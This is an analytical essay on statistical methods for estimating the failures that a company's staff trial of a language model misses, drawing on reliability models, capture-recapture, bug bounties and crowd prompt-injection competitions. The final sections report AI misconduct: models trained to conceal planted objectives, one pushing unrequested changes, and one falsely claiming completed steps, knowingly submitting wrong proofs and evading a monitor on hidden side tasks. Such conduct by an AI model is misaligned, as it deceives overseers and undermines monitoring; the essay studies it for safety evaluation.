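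A company's record with similar products also adds less evidence than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the tester again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight successful releases in a row, the ninth still has a one-in-ten chance of failing to meet the standard. Even that estimate holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when the company is releasing it because it can do more.

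### Whether the assumptions hold for a language model

The growth models assume a fixed set of faults, which is reasonable for a single snapshot of a language model because its weights don't change while employees use it. If the usage mix is also steady, each failure type has a constant failure rate, and the number of types that have occurred at least once rises along a smooth curve. Developers don't have to repair anything to get this curve, as long as they count only the first report of each type, but the Bishop–Bloomfield bound does require repairs, because a known failure type still occurs until someone fixes it.

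The assumption of a fixed set of faults fails when the developers replace the snapshot. A two-week trial that switches to a newly trained version after the first week produces the beginnings of two curves. Wood could combine releases 2 and 3 because most of the old code was still there and Tandem knew what it had added. After retraining, any behaviour may have changed a little, and there is no list of the changes. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) found that the kinds of failure reported by users of open models shifted between successive versions. In one comparison, defects in the software itself rose from 4.7% of failures to 26.5% as simpler configuration problems declined. These are shares, so the rise doesn't show that such defects became more common. But new methods of compressing the models brought new classes of failure.

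Even for conventional programs, it was doubtful to assume that repairs remove faults without creating new ones. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to repair other failures. Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairs that do nothing are easy to model, by adding a probability that the fault remains, but repairs that create new faults are much harder to model. The harm from a bad repair has no upper limit, so the only direct way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. A company that retrains its candidate model two days before launch to remove one type of failure therefore has two days of evidence about the model it releases, plus whatever it can safely infer from the older version.

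The way staff use the model changes over time. As they become less cautious, they give it longer tasks, so new types of failure may appear just as the rate of discovery was falling. Staff can also learn to avoid requests that go badly, or to phrase them in ways that work. They then find fewer failures even though the model has not improved, and members of the public who have not learned these habits will still run into those failures.

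Employees who keep to the same kinds of work cause a further problem. Brady and colleagues consider testers who spend all their time on one tenth of a uniform program. That tenth becomes as reliable as if they had done ten times as much testing on the whole program, so their own results would look excellent, but the other nine tenths do not improve. In the researchers' experience, new testers often find several important bugs quickly in software that an earlier team has finished testing. Bug bounties can help to show how much additional people find. In a staff trial, a flat discovery curve can mean that the staff have found most of the failures their own uses reveal, rather than most of the failures that exist.

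The assumption that developers see every failure is probably the most misleading for language models, because a fall in reporting looks the same as a fall in the number of failures left. Suppose 24 new failure types occur steadily every week, once each. At first employees report all of them, but as the novelty wears off, the share they report falls by 18% a week. After ten weeks the developers have about 104 reports, and their discovery curve is the Goel–Okumoto curve with $a=120$ and $b=0.2$, so they conclude that 16 types are left. But 136 types have already occurred unreported, and 24 more occur every week.

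Distinguishing between these two explanations requires data beyond the curve. If the company logs all sessions, the sampling described earlier can show whether employees reported a smaller share of failures in the last week than in the first. Duplicate reports also help, because the more often employees independently report the same failures, the fewer failures they are likely to have missed.

### Recent attempts

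Very few researchers have tried to fit growth curves to language model failures. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 uses the same mathematics for other purposes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the Goel–Okumoto formula for AI agents, but uses it for the chance that an agent has completed a task within a certain number of steps when failures are rare, not for the number of failure types. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* is about predicting when machine-learning services will go down, and an outage is much easier to observe than a bad answer. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) mentions growth models fitted to data from self-driving cars.

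*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies software reliability methods and operational profiles to language models. It leaves users to define failure and assumes that tasks are independent, though it suggests ways to relax this assumption. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) names changes in AI models as an obstacle, and lists reliability growth models that account for the AI model's version as work still to be done.

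Research on growth models for ordinary software continues, but it is also short of data. Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, tested a neural network on the discovery curves of 60 software projects. They trained it on artificial curves, generated from older formulas such as Goel and Okumoto's, because most companies keep their defect data confidential and many public collections date from the 1970s to the 1990s. The network predicted up to 23.3% more accurately than the traditional formulas. Kim and colleagues also warn that estimates become unstable when there are few finds, as is likely in a two-week trial.

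An AI company with records of past trials could check whether any of these curves work. Littlewood and Strigini recommend running several growth models on the same data and using their past predictions to judge which to trust. For each earlier language model, the developers could fit the curves to the first week of finds, predict the second week, and compare the predicted number of remaining failure types with the number of new types that the public reported. They would have to do this separately for each snapshot and measure the amount of testing by the number of uses. The near agreement for week 11 in the worked example suggests that the next week's finds are easier to predict than the number of failure types that remain. A company could use that weekly forecast to decide whether another week of the trial is worth the delay.

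## What duplicate reports say about failures that were missed

A company can estimate how many types of failure the trial missed, without fitting a growth curve, by counting how often two employees reported the same failure. Whoever sorts the reports usually merges these duplicates, so they need to be counted first.

### Two groups and their overlap

The oldest version comes from biology, where researchers call it capture–recapture. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later makes another catch. If a third of the new catch is marked, the original catch was presumably about a third of all the fish. In 1973 Basin applied this to software by treating one tester's finds as the marked animals. If staff find 40 failure types, specialists find 30 and 10 are on both lists, staff found a third of what the specialists found. So their 40 should be about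 a third of the total:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}=\frac{40\times30}{10}=120.$$

The two groups have found 60 different types between them, so about half are still unfound. This is a rough figure even if all the assumptions hold. If there are 120 types, chance alone would often produce an overlap of 8 or 12, which would change the estimate to 150 or 100.

The main assumption is that the types staff find easily are no easier than the rest for specialists. Let $x_j$ be the chance that staff find type $j$, and $y_j$ the chance that specialists do. If the groups work separately, the expected overlap is the sum of $x_jy_j$ over all $N$ types, which equals $N(\bar x\,\bar y+\operatorname{cov}(x,y))$, where the bars are averages. The estimate is therefore roughly

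$$\hat N\approx N\cdot\frac{\bar x\,\bar y}{\bar x\,\bar y+\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}.$$

If the same failures are easy for both groups to find, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low, possibly by a lot. Suppose a model has 10 easy failure types and 320 hard ones. Staff find 8 of the easy types and 32 of the hard ones, and specialists find all 10 easy types and 20 hard ones. The two groups have 8 easy types and 2 hard ones in common. The totals are again 40 for staff, 30 for specialists and 10 for both, so the estimate is again 120, but the model has 330 types.

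If the groups look in different places, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. Suppose a model has 40 failure types in office work and 40 in deliberate misuse. Staff find 35 office types and 5 misuse types, while specialists find 5 office types and 25 misuse types. On average, 7.5 types will be on both lists, which gives an estimate of 160 types, twice the true total of 80.

Staff and specialists probably differ in both ways at once, so a company that compares them can't tell which error is larger. It would do better to compare two randomly chosen halves of its staff. Both halves do the same kinds of work, so the covariance is almost certainly positive, and the result probably underestimates the number of failure types that staff use can reveal. The estimate also leaves out types that occur only in work no employee does.

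The two lists also have to be independent, which is difficult in an office. An employee who reads about a failure in a shared channel may reproduce and report it, which increases the overlap. Another may find the same failure but not report it because it is already in the channel, which reduces the overlap. The company could avoid both problems by keeping reports private until it has counted the duplicates.

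Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the method on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight NASA software professionals had inspected each document. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these inspectors and compared the estimates based on each team's findings with the true numbers. Most estimates were too low. No formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and one estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number.

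Briand and colleagues recommended a formula called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with $k$ inspectors, it estimates the total as the number of defects found plus $(k-1)/k$ times the number that only one inspector found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review, found that most evaluations recommended the same approach, but that the field still needed experience of applying it. A staff trial has thousands of "inspectors", though each sees only a tiny part of what the model does.

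### Failure types seen only once

The jackknife relies on defects that only one person found, and the Good–Turing estimate uses a similar idea. If $f_1$ is the number of failure types that occurred exactly once in $n$ uses, the chance that the next use shows a new type is about

$$U\approx\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that a use that came last would have shown a new type only if it contained a type that occurred in none of the others, and exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ uses contained such a type.

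*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species. An ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest catches some species hundreds of times and others only once, and the rare catches provide most of the information about the species still missing. Böhme applied this idea to a fuzzer, a program that tests other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The "species" were the different paths through an image-processing library's code.

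After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the fuzzer could expect a new path about every 142,000 inputs, or every minute and a half. But it had found nothing new for 18 minutes, and a tester might well have stopped. Twelve hours later, only 31 seconds had passed since the last new path, but just 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. In both cases, the time since the last new path was a poor guide to how long the next would take.

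If 24 failure types each occurred exactly once in a staff trial of 1.2 million uses, the estimated chance that the next use shows a new type would be 24 in 1.2 million, or 1 in 50,000. This is also the combined failure rate of all unseen types. Unlike Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound, this estimate doesn't require guessing how many types exist. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, the rate would mean 50,000 such failures a day, if the public used the model as staff do. Böhme similarly cautions that estimates from a fuzzer apply only to inputs it can generate.

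Missing reports make the estimate too low. If only one failure in 20 reaches the developers, and the 24 types were each reported once, the 1.2 million uses give them as much information as 60,000 fully observed ones. The combined rate of the unreported types is then about 1 in 2,500, or a million failures a day. An engineer who reports the same failure three times also distorts the count by making that failure look common. Counting people instead of uses avoids this. If 24 types each came from exactly one of 3,000 employees, the company can expect one new type for every 125 similar employees it adds.

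The number of unseen types is harder to estimate than their combined rate. Böhme uses the Chao1 formula, which adds about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of types found, where $f_1$ is the number seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. With 24 types seen once and 12 seen twice, the formula adds 24. With random sampling, this estimate tends to be too low, because a thousand types that each occur once in a billion uses would barely change either count.

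In Böhme's example, the formula's estimate was too high. After 12 hours it implied that about 1,430 paths were still undiscovered, but the fuzzer found only 448 more in the rest of the week, and by then the estimate of what remained had dropped to 16. The likely reason is that the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting, instead of sampling at random. Employees who probe further after seeing a strange answer behave a little like this.

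*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate can be useful even when a test reveals no failures. The tester counts every kind of behaviour, good or bad. An unseen failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of a new failure. A program's paths are easy to tell apart, but no two long answers from a language model are identical, so the bound would depend almost entirely on how coarsely someone grouped them.

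### When two reports describe the same failure

All these estimates depend on deciding which reports are duplicates. In the example with 40 and 30 finds, a reviewer who missed five of the ten matches would double the estimate from 120 to 240, and one who wrongly matched five more pairs would reduce it to 80.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) shows that automatic rules for sorting crashes can badly miscount bugs. The researchers took 57,142 inputs that crashed a small program and ran each one on 812 later versions. If a repair stopped a group of inputs from crashing the program, they counted that group as one bug. Nearly all the inputs came from nine bugs. A common rule, based on which parts of the code had run, had counted 57,044 distinct crashes. A better rule, based on the chain of function calls before the crash, gave 595. But about 16% of its groups contained crashes from more than one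 bug, so a tester who kept one example from each group could have missed a bug. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both overcounted and wrongly merged bugs in more recent tools.

Developers of language models can't settle this the same way, because retraining a model may change many behaviours at once. They have to decide whether flattery, for instance, is one type of failure or several. Splitting failures into more types leaves more types that occur only once and fewer matches between groups, which raises every estimate, and merging types does the opposite. A company could at least choose its rule for sorting failures before counting them, then repeat the calculation with a coarser rule.

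### Duplicates in Chromium and Firefox

The most data on duplicate reports comes from web browsers. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues analysed 25,358 reports of security flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and 6,066 in Firefox. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if more than one person reported it.

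| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered at least once | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until repair | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

The public uses stable releases, while development releases are mainly for testers. Around nine flaws in ten were reported only once. A simple capture–recapture calculation based on that figure would greatly overestimate how many flaws remain, because a flaw can't be rediscovered once it has been repaired. In Chromium's development releases, a second finder had an average of only 12 days before the repair. After accounting for repair times and the number of reporters, Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are harder to find in stable releases, presumably because testers have already removed many of the easy ones.

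Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report, then became rare but continued for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others can stay hidden for long periods. If so, most duplicates are reports of the easy flaws, so capture–recapture underestimates the total.

Insiders and outsiders also reported different mixtures of flaws. In Chromium, 32.5% of internal reports concerned programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, while external reports most often concerned programs using memory they had already released. The flaws reported by the two groups differed in severity and in the parts of the browser they affected. However, with this many reports, even modest differences are statistically significant, and two groups that report different mixtures can still find many of the same flaws.

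"Internal" also includes far more than employees. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Chromium, found that 7,505 of the 11,632 internal reports came from automated tools. The differences remained when the researchers compared outsiders only with human insiders. In stable releases, the memory errors most common among insiders made up 43% of insiders' reports and 22% of outsiders' reports. Outsiders reported relatively more flaws in the user interface. These insiders were largely security staff, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about employees doing ordinary work.

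### Planting failures to see whether testers find them

A developer can also plant faults in a program and count how many the testers find. Mills proposed this method, called fault seeding, in 1972. If the testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, along with 60 real ones, they have apparently found three quarters of the real faults too, so the program had about 80. The calculation is capture–recapture, with the planted faults as the marked animals. It underestimates the total if planted faults are easier to find than real ones.

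Planted bugs are often easier to find than natural ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for more than 83 years of computer time on programs with planted bugs. The fuzzers found most of the planted bugs, but none of at least 50 natural bugs that people had already reported in the same programs. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the natural bugs needed an error detector that was switched off, and 17 needed settings that the tests did not use. But the planted bugs were also easier to reach. In three of the programs, 85% of them were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers reached quickly. A list of constants from the programs also made many planted bugs easier to find: one fuzzer found 15 of 861 without the list and 655 with it.

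Researchers can plant a failure in a language model through training. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process, trained it further to conceal this, and had four teams who didn't know the objective investigate it. Three teams found it. That is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and a single planted objective gives little idea of how easily teams would find others.

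Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 14 behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess it, which made 56 models with one behaviour each. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times, making up to ten guesses about its behaviour each time. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

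The agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. Using chat alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17. It rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Success also depended on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, so a company could get very different estimates of how much its testers find from the same list of behaviours, depending on how it planted them.

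A staff trial might do worse than this agent, because the agent knew there was something to find and employees at work don't. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. But a staff trial might also do better, because the models had learned to hide their planted behaviours, which most ordinary failures don't involve, and because thousands of employees will try things that one agent does not.

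A company could measure more directly how often its own staff report failures by planting some in the trial. For example, software could insert a harmless error, such as a wrong publication date, into one answer in 6,000 and correct it a few minutes later. Over 1.2 million uses, that makes 200 planted errors. If employees reported 10 of them, the company would estimate that about 5% of such errors reach the developers (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 9%). Staff would probably report a dangerous answer more often than a wrong date, and flattery less often, so the company would need several kinds of planted failure. It would also have to decide whether to warn employees. Watching for planted signals on their radar screens helped keep operators of an early American air-defence system alert. A warning might also keep staff alert, but the measured share would then be higher than in a trial where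 nobody expected planted errors.

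## What bug bounties show about adding more testers

A company that suspects its staff trial missed many failures can extend the trial or add testers. The best data on the effect of adding testers comes from bug bounties, in which a company offers to pay outsiders who report flaws in its software, usually security flaws. Before paying, the company has to check each report, set duplicates aside and record who sent it and when. Bounty programmes therefore produce a record of who reported each confirmed flaw and when, which few staff trials do.

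### A formula from usability testing

The simplest model of adding testers comes from research on how easy software is to use. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted one formula to eleven studies in which people either tried out a program or inspected it for problems. Suppose a program has $N$ problems and an average tester has a chance $\lambda$ of revealing an average problem. All $i$ testers miss that problem with probability $(1-\lambda)^i$, so together they should find

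$$N\,\bigl(1-(1-\lambda)^i\bigr)$$

problems. This is the earlier detection formula with people in place of uses. The average $\lambda$ was 0.31, at which five testers find 84% of the problems and 15 find more than 99%.

The value of $\lambda$ depends heavily on who is testing. For one telephone banking system, it was 0.21 among non-specialists, 0.38 among usability specialists, and 0.58 among specialists who also knew that kind of system.

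The formula also treats every problem as equally easy to find. Nielsen and Landauer knew that this was false, but argued that adding up random processes with different rates gives another process of the same kind. That is true of the total number of times testers run into problems. It isn't true of the number of *different* problems they run into, which is what a company wants to know. If problem $j$ has its own chance $\lambda_j$, the expected number found is

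$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(1-(1-\lambda_j)^i\bigr),$$

and this can never exceed what the simple formula gives for the average $\lambda$.

The simple formula can greatly overstate how many problems testers find when some problems are much harder to find than others. Suppose half the problems each have a 60% chance of being found by any one tester and the other half a 2% chance, which again averages 31%. Five testers then find 54% of the problems instead of the 84% the formula gives, and 15 testers find 63% instead of more than 99%. Finding 95% takes 114 testers, while the formula gives nine.

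One of the eleven studies shows signs of this. Fifteen people tested a suite of office programs and revealed 145 problems, 76 of which came up with only one person. The fitted formula put the total at 166 and $\lambda$ at 0.12, which predicts that a sixteenth tester would reveal two or three new problems. The Good–Turing estimate from the previous section, applied to people, predicts 76/15, or about five new problems.

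### How finds grew with the number of bounty hunters

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. Across these programmes, the number of bugs found, $B$, grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, $h$:

$$B\propto h^{1.10}.$$

A programme with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many finds.

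Individual researchers, by contrast, soon stopped finding bugs in any one programme. Among the more productive people, the share who found more than $x$ bugs in a programme fell roughly as $x^{-1.63}$. Because the exponent is above 1, the average number of finds per person settles at a finite value as more people join. The paper also reports a maximum number of finds per person, which it gives as about 40 in the text and about 400 in a caption, but the average is finite either way.

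Researchers also had a financial reason to move on to other programmes. Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's $k$th find fell as $k^{-1.85}$, so tenth finds were only about 1.4% as common as first finds. Total rewards rose only as $k^{1.40}$, so the expected payoff fell as $k^{-0.45}$. By the same calculation, the expected payoff for someone who searched many programmes rose slowly, as $k^{0.19}$. In the simplest of the study's statistical models, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports a month for each new programme launched.

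Maillart and colleagues see this as support for Brady and colleagues' theory of slowing discovery, described earlier. Each person brings different skills and habits, which amounts to a slightly different environment for the software. Once a person has found what those skills and habits can expose, another month of their work finds little, while a newcomer tries different things.

I find the explanation plausible, but the data can't establish it.

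A researcher who stops after three finds may have run out of ideas, or may have found an easier programme. The growth in finds with $h$ is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the data came from records of rewards, which probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If everyone counted has at least one find, finds are bound to rise with the number of people. Large programmes may also have more researchers because their software has more bugs. The exponent comes from comparing different programmes, so doubling the researchers in one of them might add far fewer finds than the exponent implies.

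More time also brought diminishing returns. After the initial rush, a typical programme's weekly finds declined as $t^{-0.4}$, which makes the 40th week about 40% as productive as the fourth. The decline may have been this slow partly because new people could join throughout. A staff trial gains new testers only if the company invites them.

### How much a few people contribute

*Fixing a Hole*, a book chapter by Ryan Ellis and colleagues, covers 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's own programme over 45 months. According to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins*, the 7% of participants with ten or more finds earned 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%, so the other 93% supplied most of the finds. That split is less lopsided than suggested by Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*, which reported the chapter's main claim to be that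 an elite few produce the most and best reports. Trail of Bits sells security audits and presents the chapter as an argument for hiring consultants.

The result is close to what Maillart and colleagues' curve implies. If finds per person followed a power law with an exponent of 1.63, even among people with few finds, the top 7% of people would have about 36% of the finds.

Even the best hunters found only about one bug a month, which is slow for a two-week trial. The top 1% at Facebook were seven people who found 274 bugs in total, or 0.87 a month each. The top six on HackerOne averaged 1.17 a month each. The top 1% on HackerOne also spread their work across programmes, submitting bugs to an average of nearly five each.

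Reporting of security flaws in open-source software can be more concentrated. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues traced 4,756 flaws in Mozilla's products, the Apache web server, PHP and the Linux kernel to 2,193 people and organisations. About 20% of them made about 80% of the reports. Yet first-time reporters made a significant share of each year's reports in all four projects, so a project that kept only its proven reporters would have lost many reports.

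Opening a programme to everybody also brings in many worthless reports. According to Trail of Bits, only 4–5% of reports submitted to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. Someone had to read 20 to 25 reports for each one that earned a bounty, although some of the rejected reports will have been duplicates of real flaws. Those figures date from before language models could write a convincing report in seconds, which has made reports easier to produce but no easier to check.

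### Google's higher rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used Google's internal data to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The study counted 957 confirmed, distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers and left out the many reports that led to nothing.

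After the increase, the programme received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month (95% confidence interval 4 to 22) than the roughly 37 it had received before. The number in Google's most sensitive systems (Tier 0) rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month. Tier 0 refers to the importance of the system, so a flaw there can still be mild. Flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity rose by 5.6 a month, but that rise was statistically significant in only one of the four tests.

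Two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the higher rewards caused the increase. However, Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have contributed. The Tier 0 figures are also small, with six flaws before the rewards rose and 20 after.

Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the average payment would bring in only about 20% more vulnerabilities overall. The number of newcomers did not rise much either, and the vast majority of them never found a confirmed bug. Google got more of what it wanted mainly because a small group of very productive newcomers arrived and experienced researchers turned to the most valuable targets. A company running a staff trial could also redirect its testers at little expense, by asking some employees to spend an afternoon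 on a kind of use that the trial has barely covered.

### When extra testers are copies of each other

Automated testing shows what happens when extra testers bring no new skills or habits. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed automated tests of almost 300 open-source programs, which used more than four years of processor time. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. But each fixed increase in the number of bugs found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines. If each doubling reveals one more bug, ten more bugs require 1,024 times as many machines.

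As in Brady and colleagues' model, common bugs turn up early, and most of the extra work goes into finding them again. If employees were as alike as these machines, a trial with 3,000 of them would have to grow to about three million to get the benefit of ten more doublings.

Böhme and Falk simulated larger fleets by shortening the times in recorded tests, as if more machines had shared the work perfectly. *UltraFuzz* (2020) challenges their law with an experiment in which well-coordinated machines sped up testing by a factor greater than the number of machines. This may not change the overall pattern, because even if $m$ machines did the work of $m^{1.2}$, the number of new bugs would still grow only with the logarithm of $m$.

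Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues on theoretical grounds that twelve different automated testers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. The argument resembles Maillart and colleagues' explanation of why new people help. It also suggests a problem for bounty programmes now that hunters can use AI agents to search for bugs. If many hunters rely on the same few models, their searches may be less varied than the number of hunters suggests.

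### Crowds testing language models

Public events have now put large numbers of people to work on language models. Two competitions on Gray Swan's testing platform provide the fullest counts. In both, participants tried to make AI agents take specific harmful actions in simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers the first competition, held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues cover the second:

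| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
|---|---|---|
| People | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per person | about 900 | 585 |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
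| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Most of these successes are repeats. The first competition had 44 scenarios and 22 models, so at most 968 successes could be the first for their scenario and model. In the second, successes rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. Nobody was repairing the models during the competition, so participants could keep using whatever had worked, and the steady rise doesn't show that they kept finding new methods at the same rate.

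The number of scenarios in which a model failed is closer to a count of failure types. In the second competition, participants made Claude Opus 4.5 fail in 13 of 37 scenarios with about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 with about 19,600. The organisers had chosen each harmful action in advance and told participants what it was, so even these failures are not the kind of discovery that matters for a staff trial.

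Dziemian and colleagues report that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers also grouped successful attempts that were nearly identical. The largest group contained 63 attempts, all by one person, and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. One person's idea can therefore account for far more of a model's weaknesses than that person's share of the successes would suggest.

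Smaller events show that sign-up numbers can be misleading. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest for which 504 people registered and 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last of the eleven. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that a pilot exercise for the US standards institute NIST in late 2024 enrolled 457 people to test three models.

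At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, organisers invited hackers to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model, that contradicted its documentation. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that they paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. To decide which reports counted, judges had to separate systematic flaws from single bad answers. A company has to make the same distinction when it reads reports from its own staff.

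### From bounty hunters to employees

Employees have less reason than bounty hunters to look for flaws or report them. Bounty programmes pay hunters only for flaws they report, so hunters probably report most of what they think will qualify, although Trail of Bits notes that they can try to sell a critical flaw elsewhere for much more. Employees aren't paid for finding flaws and mostly want to finish their work. A staff trial may therefore get fewer worthless reports than a bounty programme, but it will also miss many real failures that a hunter would have reported.

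Skill probably matters less in a staff trial than in a bug bounty, at least for ordinary failures. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that people generally don't stumble on security flaws while browsing the web. But anyone who asks a model for references can receive an invented one. The number of different tasks staff try may therefore matter more than having a few exceptional testers.

Paying employees for the failures they find would probably increase reporting, but it could also lead them to hunt for bugs instead of using the system normally. Google's experienced researchers moved towards the targets that paid best, and employees might also look for whatever failures were easiest to claim. The trial would then be a less useful measure of how often people encounter failures in normal work.

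The growth in finds as people join is the hardest bug bounty result to apply to staff testing. Suppose a trial with 3,000 employees has found 40 failure types. If finds grew as they did across the HackerOne programmes, doubling the number of employees in the trial would bring the total to about 86. If each doubling added seven types, as in the earlier example based on Brady and colleagues' model, the total would be 47. For employees with similar jobs, growth would probably be closer to the second case.

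A company can check this with its own records by repeatedly picking half of its employees at random and counting the failure types that each half reported. If half the staff typically reported 36 of the 40 types, the other half added only four. Since each extra person adds less on average than the one before, another 3,000 similar employees should add at most about eight.

Testers who do different kinds of work could find more than additional engineers would. Suppose a model has 100 types of failure, and each engineer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding and reporting each of 60 types. The other 40 occur in other kinds of work, so an engineer's chance with each is only 1 in 100,000. A trial with 3,000 engineers would find about 58 types, and another 3,000 engineers would find four more. If people in other occupations have a 1-in-1,000 chance with each of those 40 types and no chance with the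 rest, adding 300 of them to the first trial instead would find ten more. Some of these people may already work for the company, in finance, law or customer support, while others would have to come from outside, as contracted experts do.

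## What staff use has found in frontier models

AI companies publish few details of their staff trials, but since 2025 Anthropic has described internal use in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In July 2026, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn one model from its staff and later restored their access.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025

Late in the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic let its staff use several early snapshots, which gradually spread through the company. Anthropic asked staff several times to report worrying or surprising behaviour, and gathered informal feedback throughout. Staff submitted hundreds of observations. Many raised useful concerns, but none showed systematic deception or any other highly unexpected misbehaviour.

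An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, also reviewed about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions in Claude Code. The review found that Sonnet 4.5 very occasionally took security risks, such as writing code with weaker protections than the engineer intended or pushing a change to an internal system without being explicitly asked. In the cases the review caught, Sonnet 4.5 did not try to hide what it was doing. Anthropic concluded that such behaviour was rare and no more common than in earlier models.

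With a 10% sample, an action that happened once had a 90% chance of going unreviewed. It would have had to happen 29 times to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, and Sonnet 4 would still have had to recognise the problem. The monitoring was therefore good evidence about common behaviour but could easily have missed rare behaviour.

### The 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview

Before 2026, Anthropic's staff could start using a snapshot as soon as it had done well enough in evaluations run during training. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that the company added the 24-hour review described above. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, where it could have acted on company computers.

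Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Automated auditors tested how the model behaved in simulated conversations, and the team ran it on a week of real coding requests from staff. The team also checked whether it deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous abilities. Security staff tested whether it would help steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

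The model refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure, and the team found no evidence that it had coherent goals of its own. But it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect mathematical proofs. It was also better than its predecessor at finishing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them. Research leaders reviewed the findings and allowed wider use.

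Anthropic later wrote in a retrospective that the check had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring. It explained that the automated auditors struggled to imitate very long working sessions, and that many of the worst behaviours were too rare to show up without a large number of transcripts. It added that the small group missed much of the variety of ordinary staff use, and that the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

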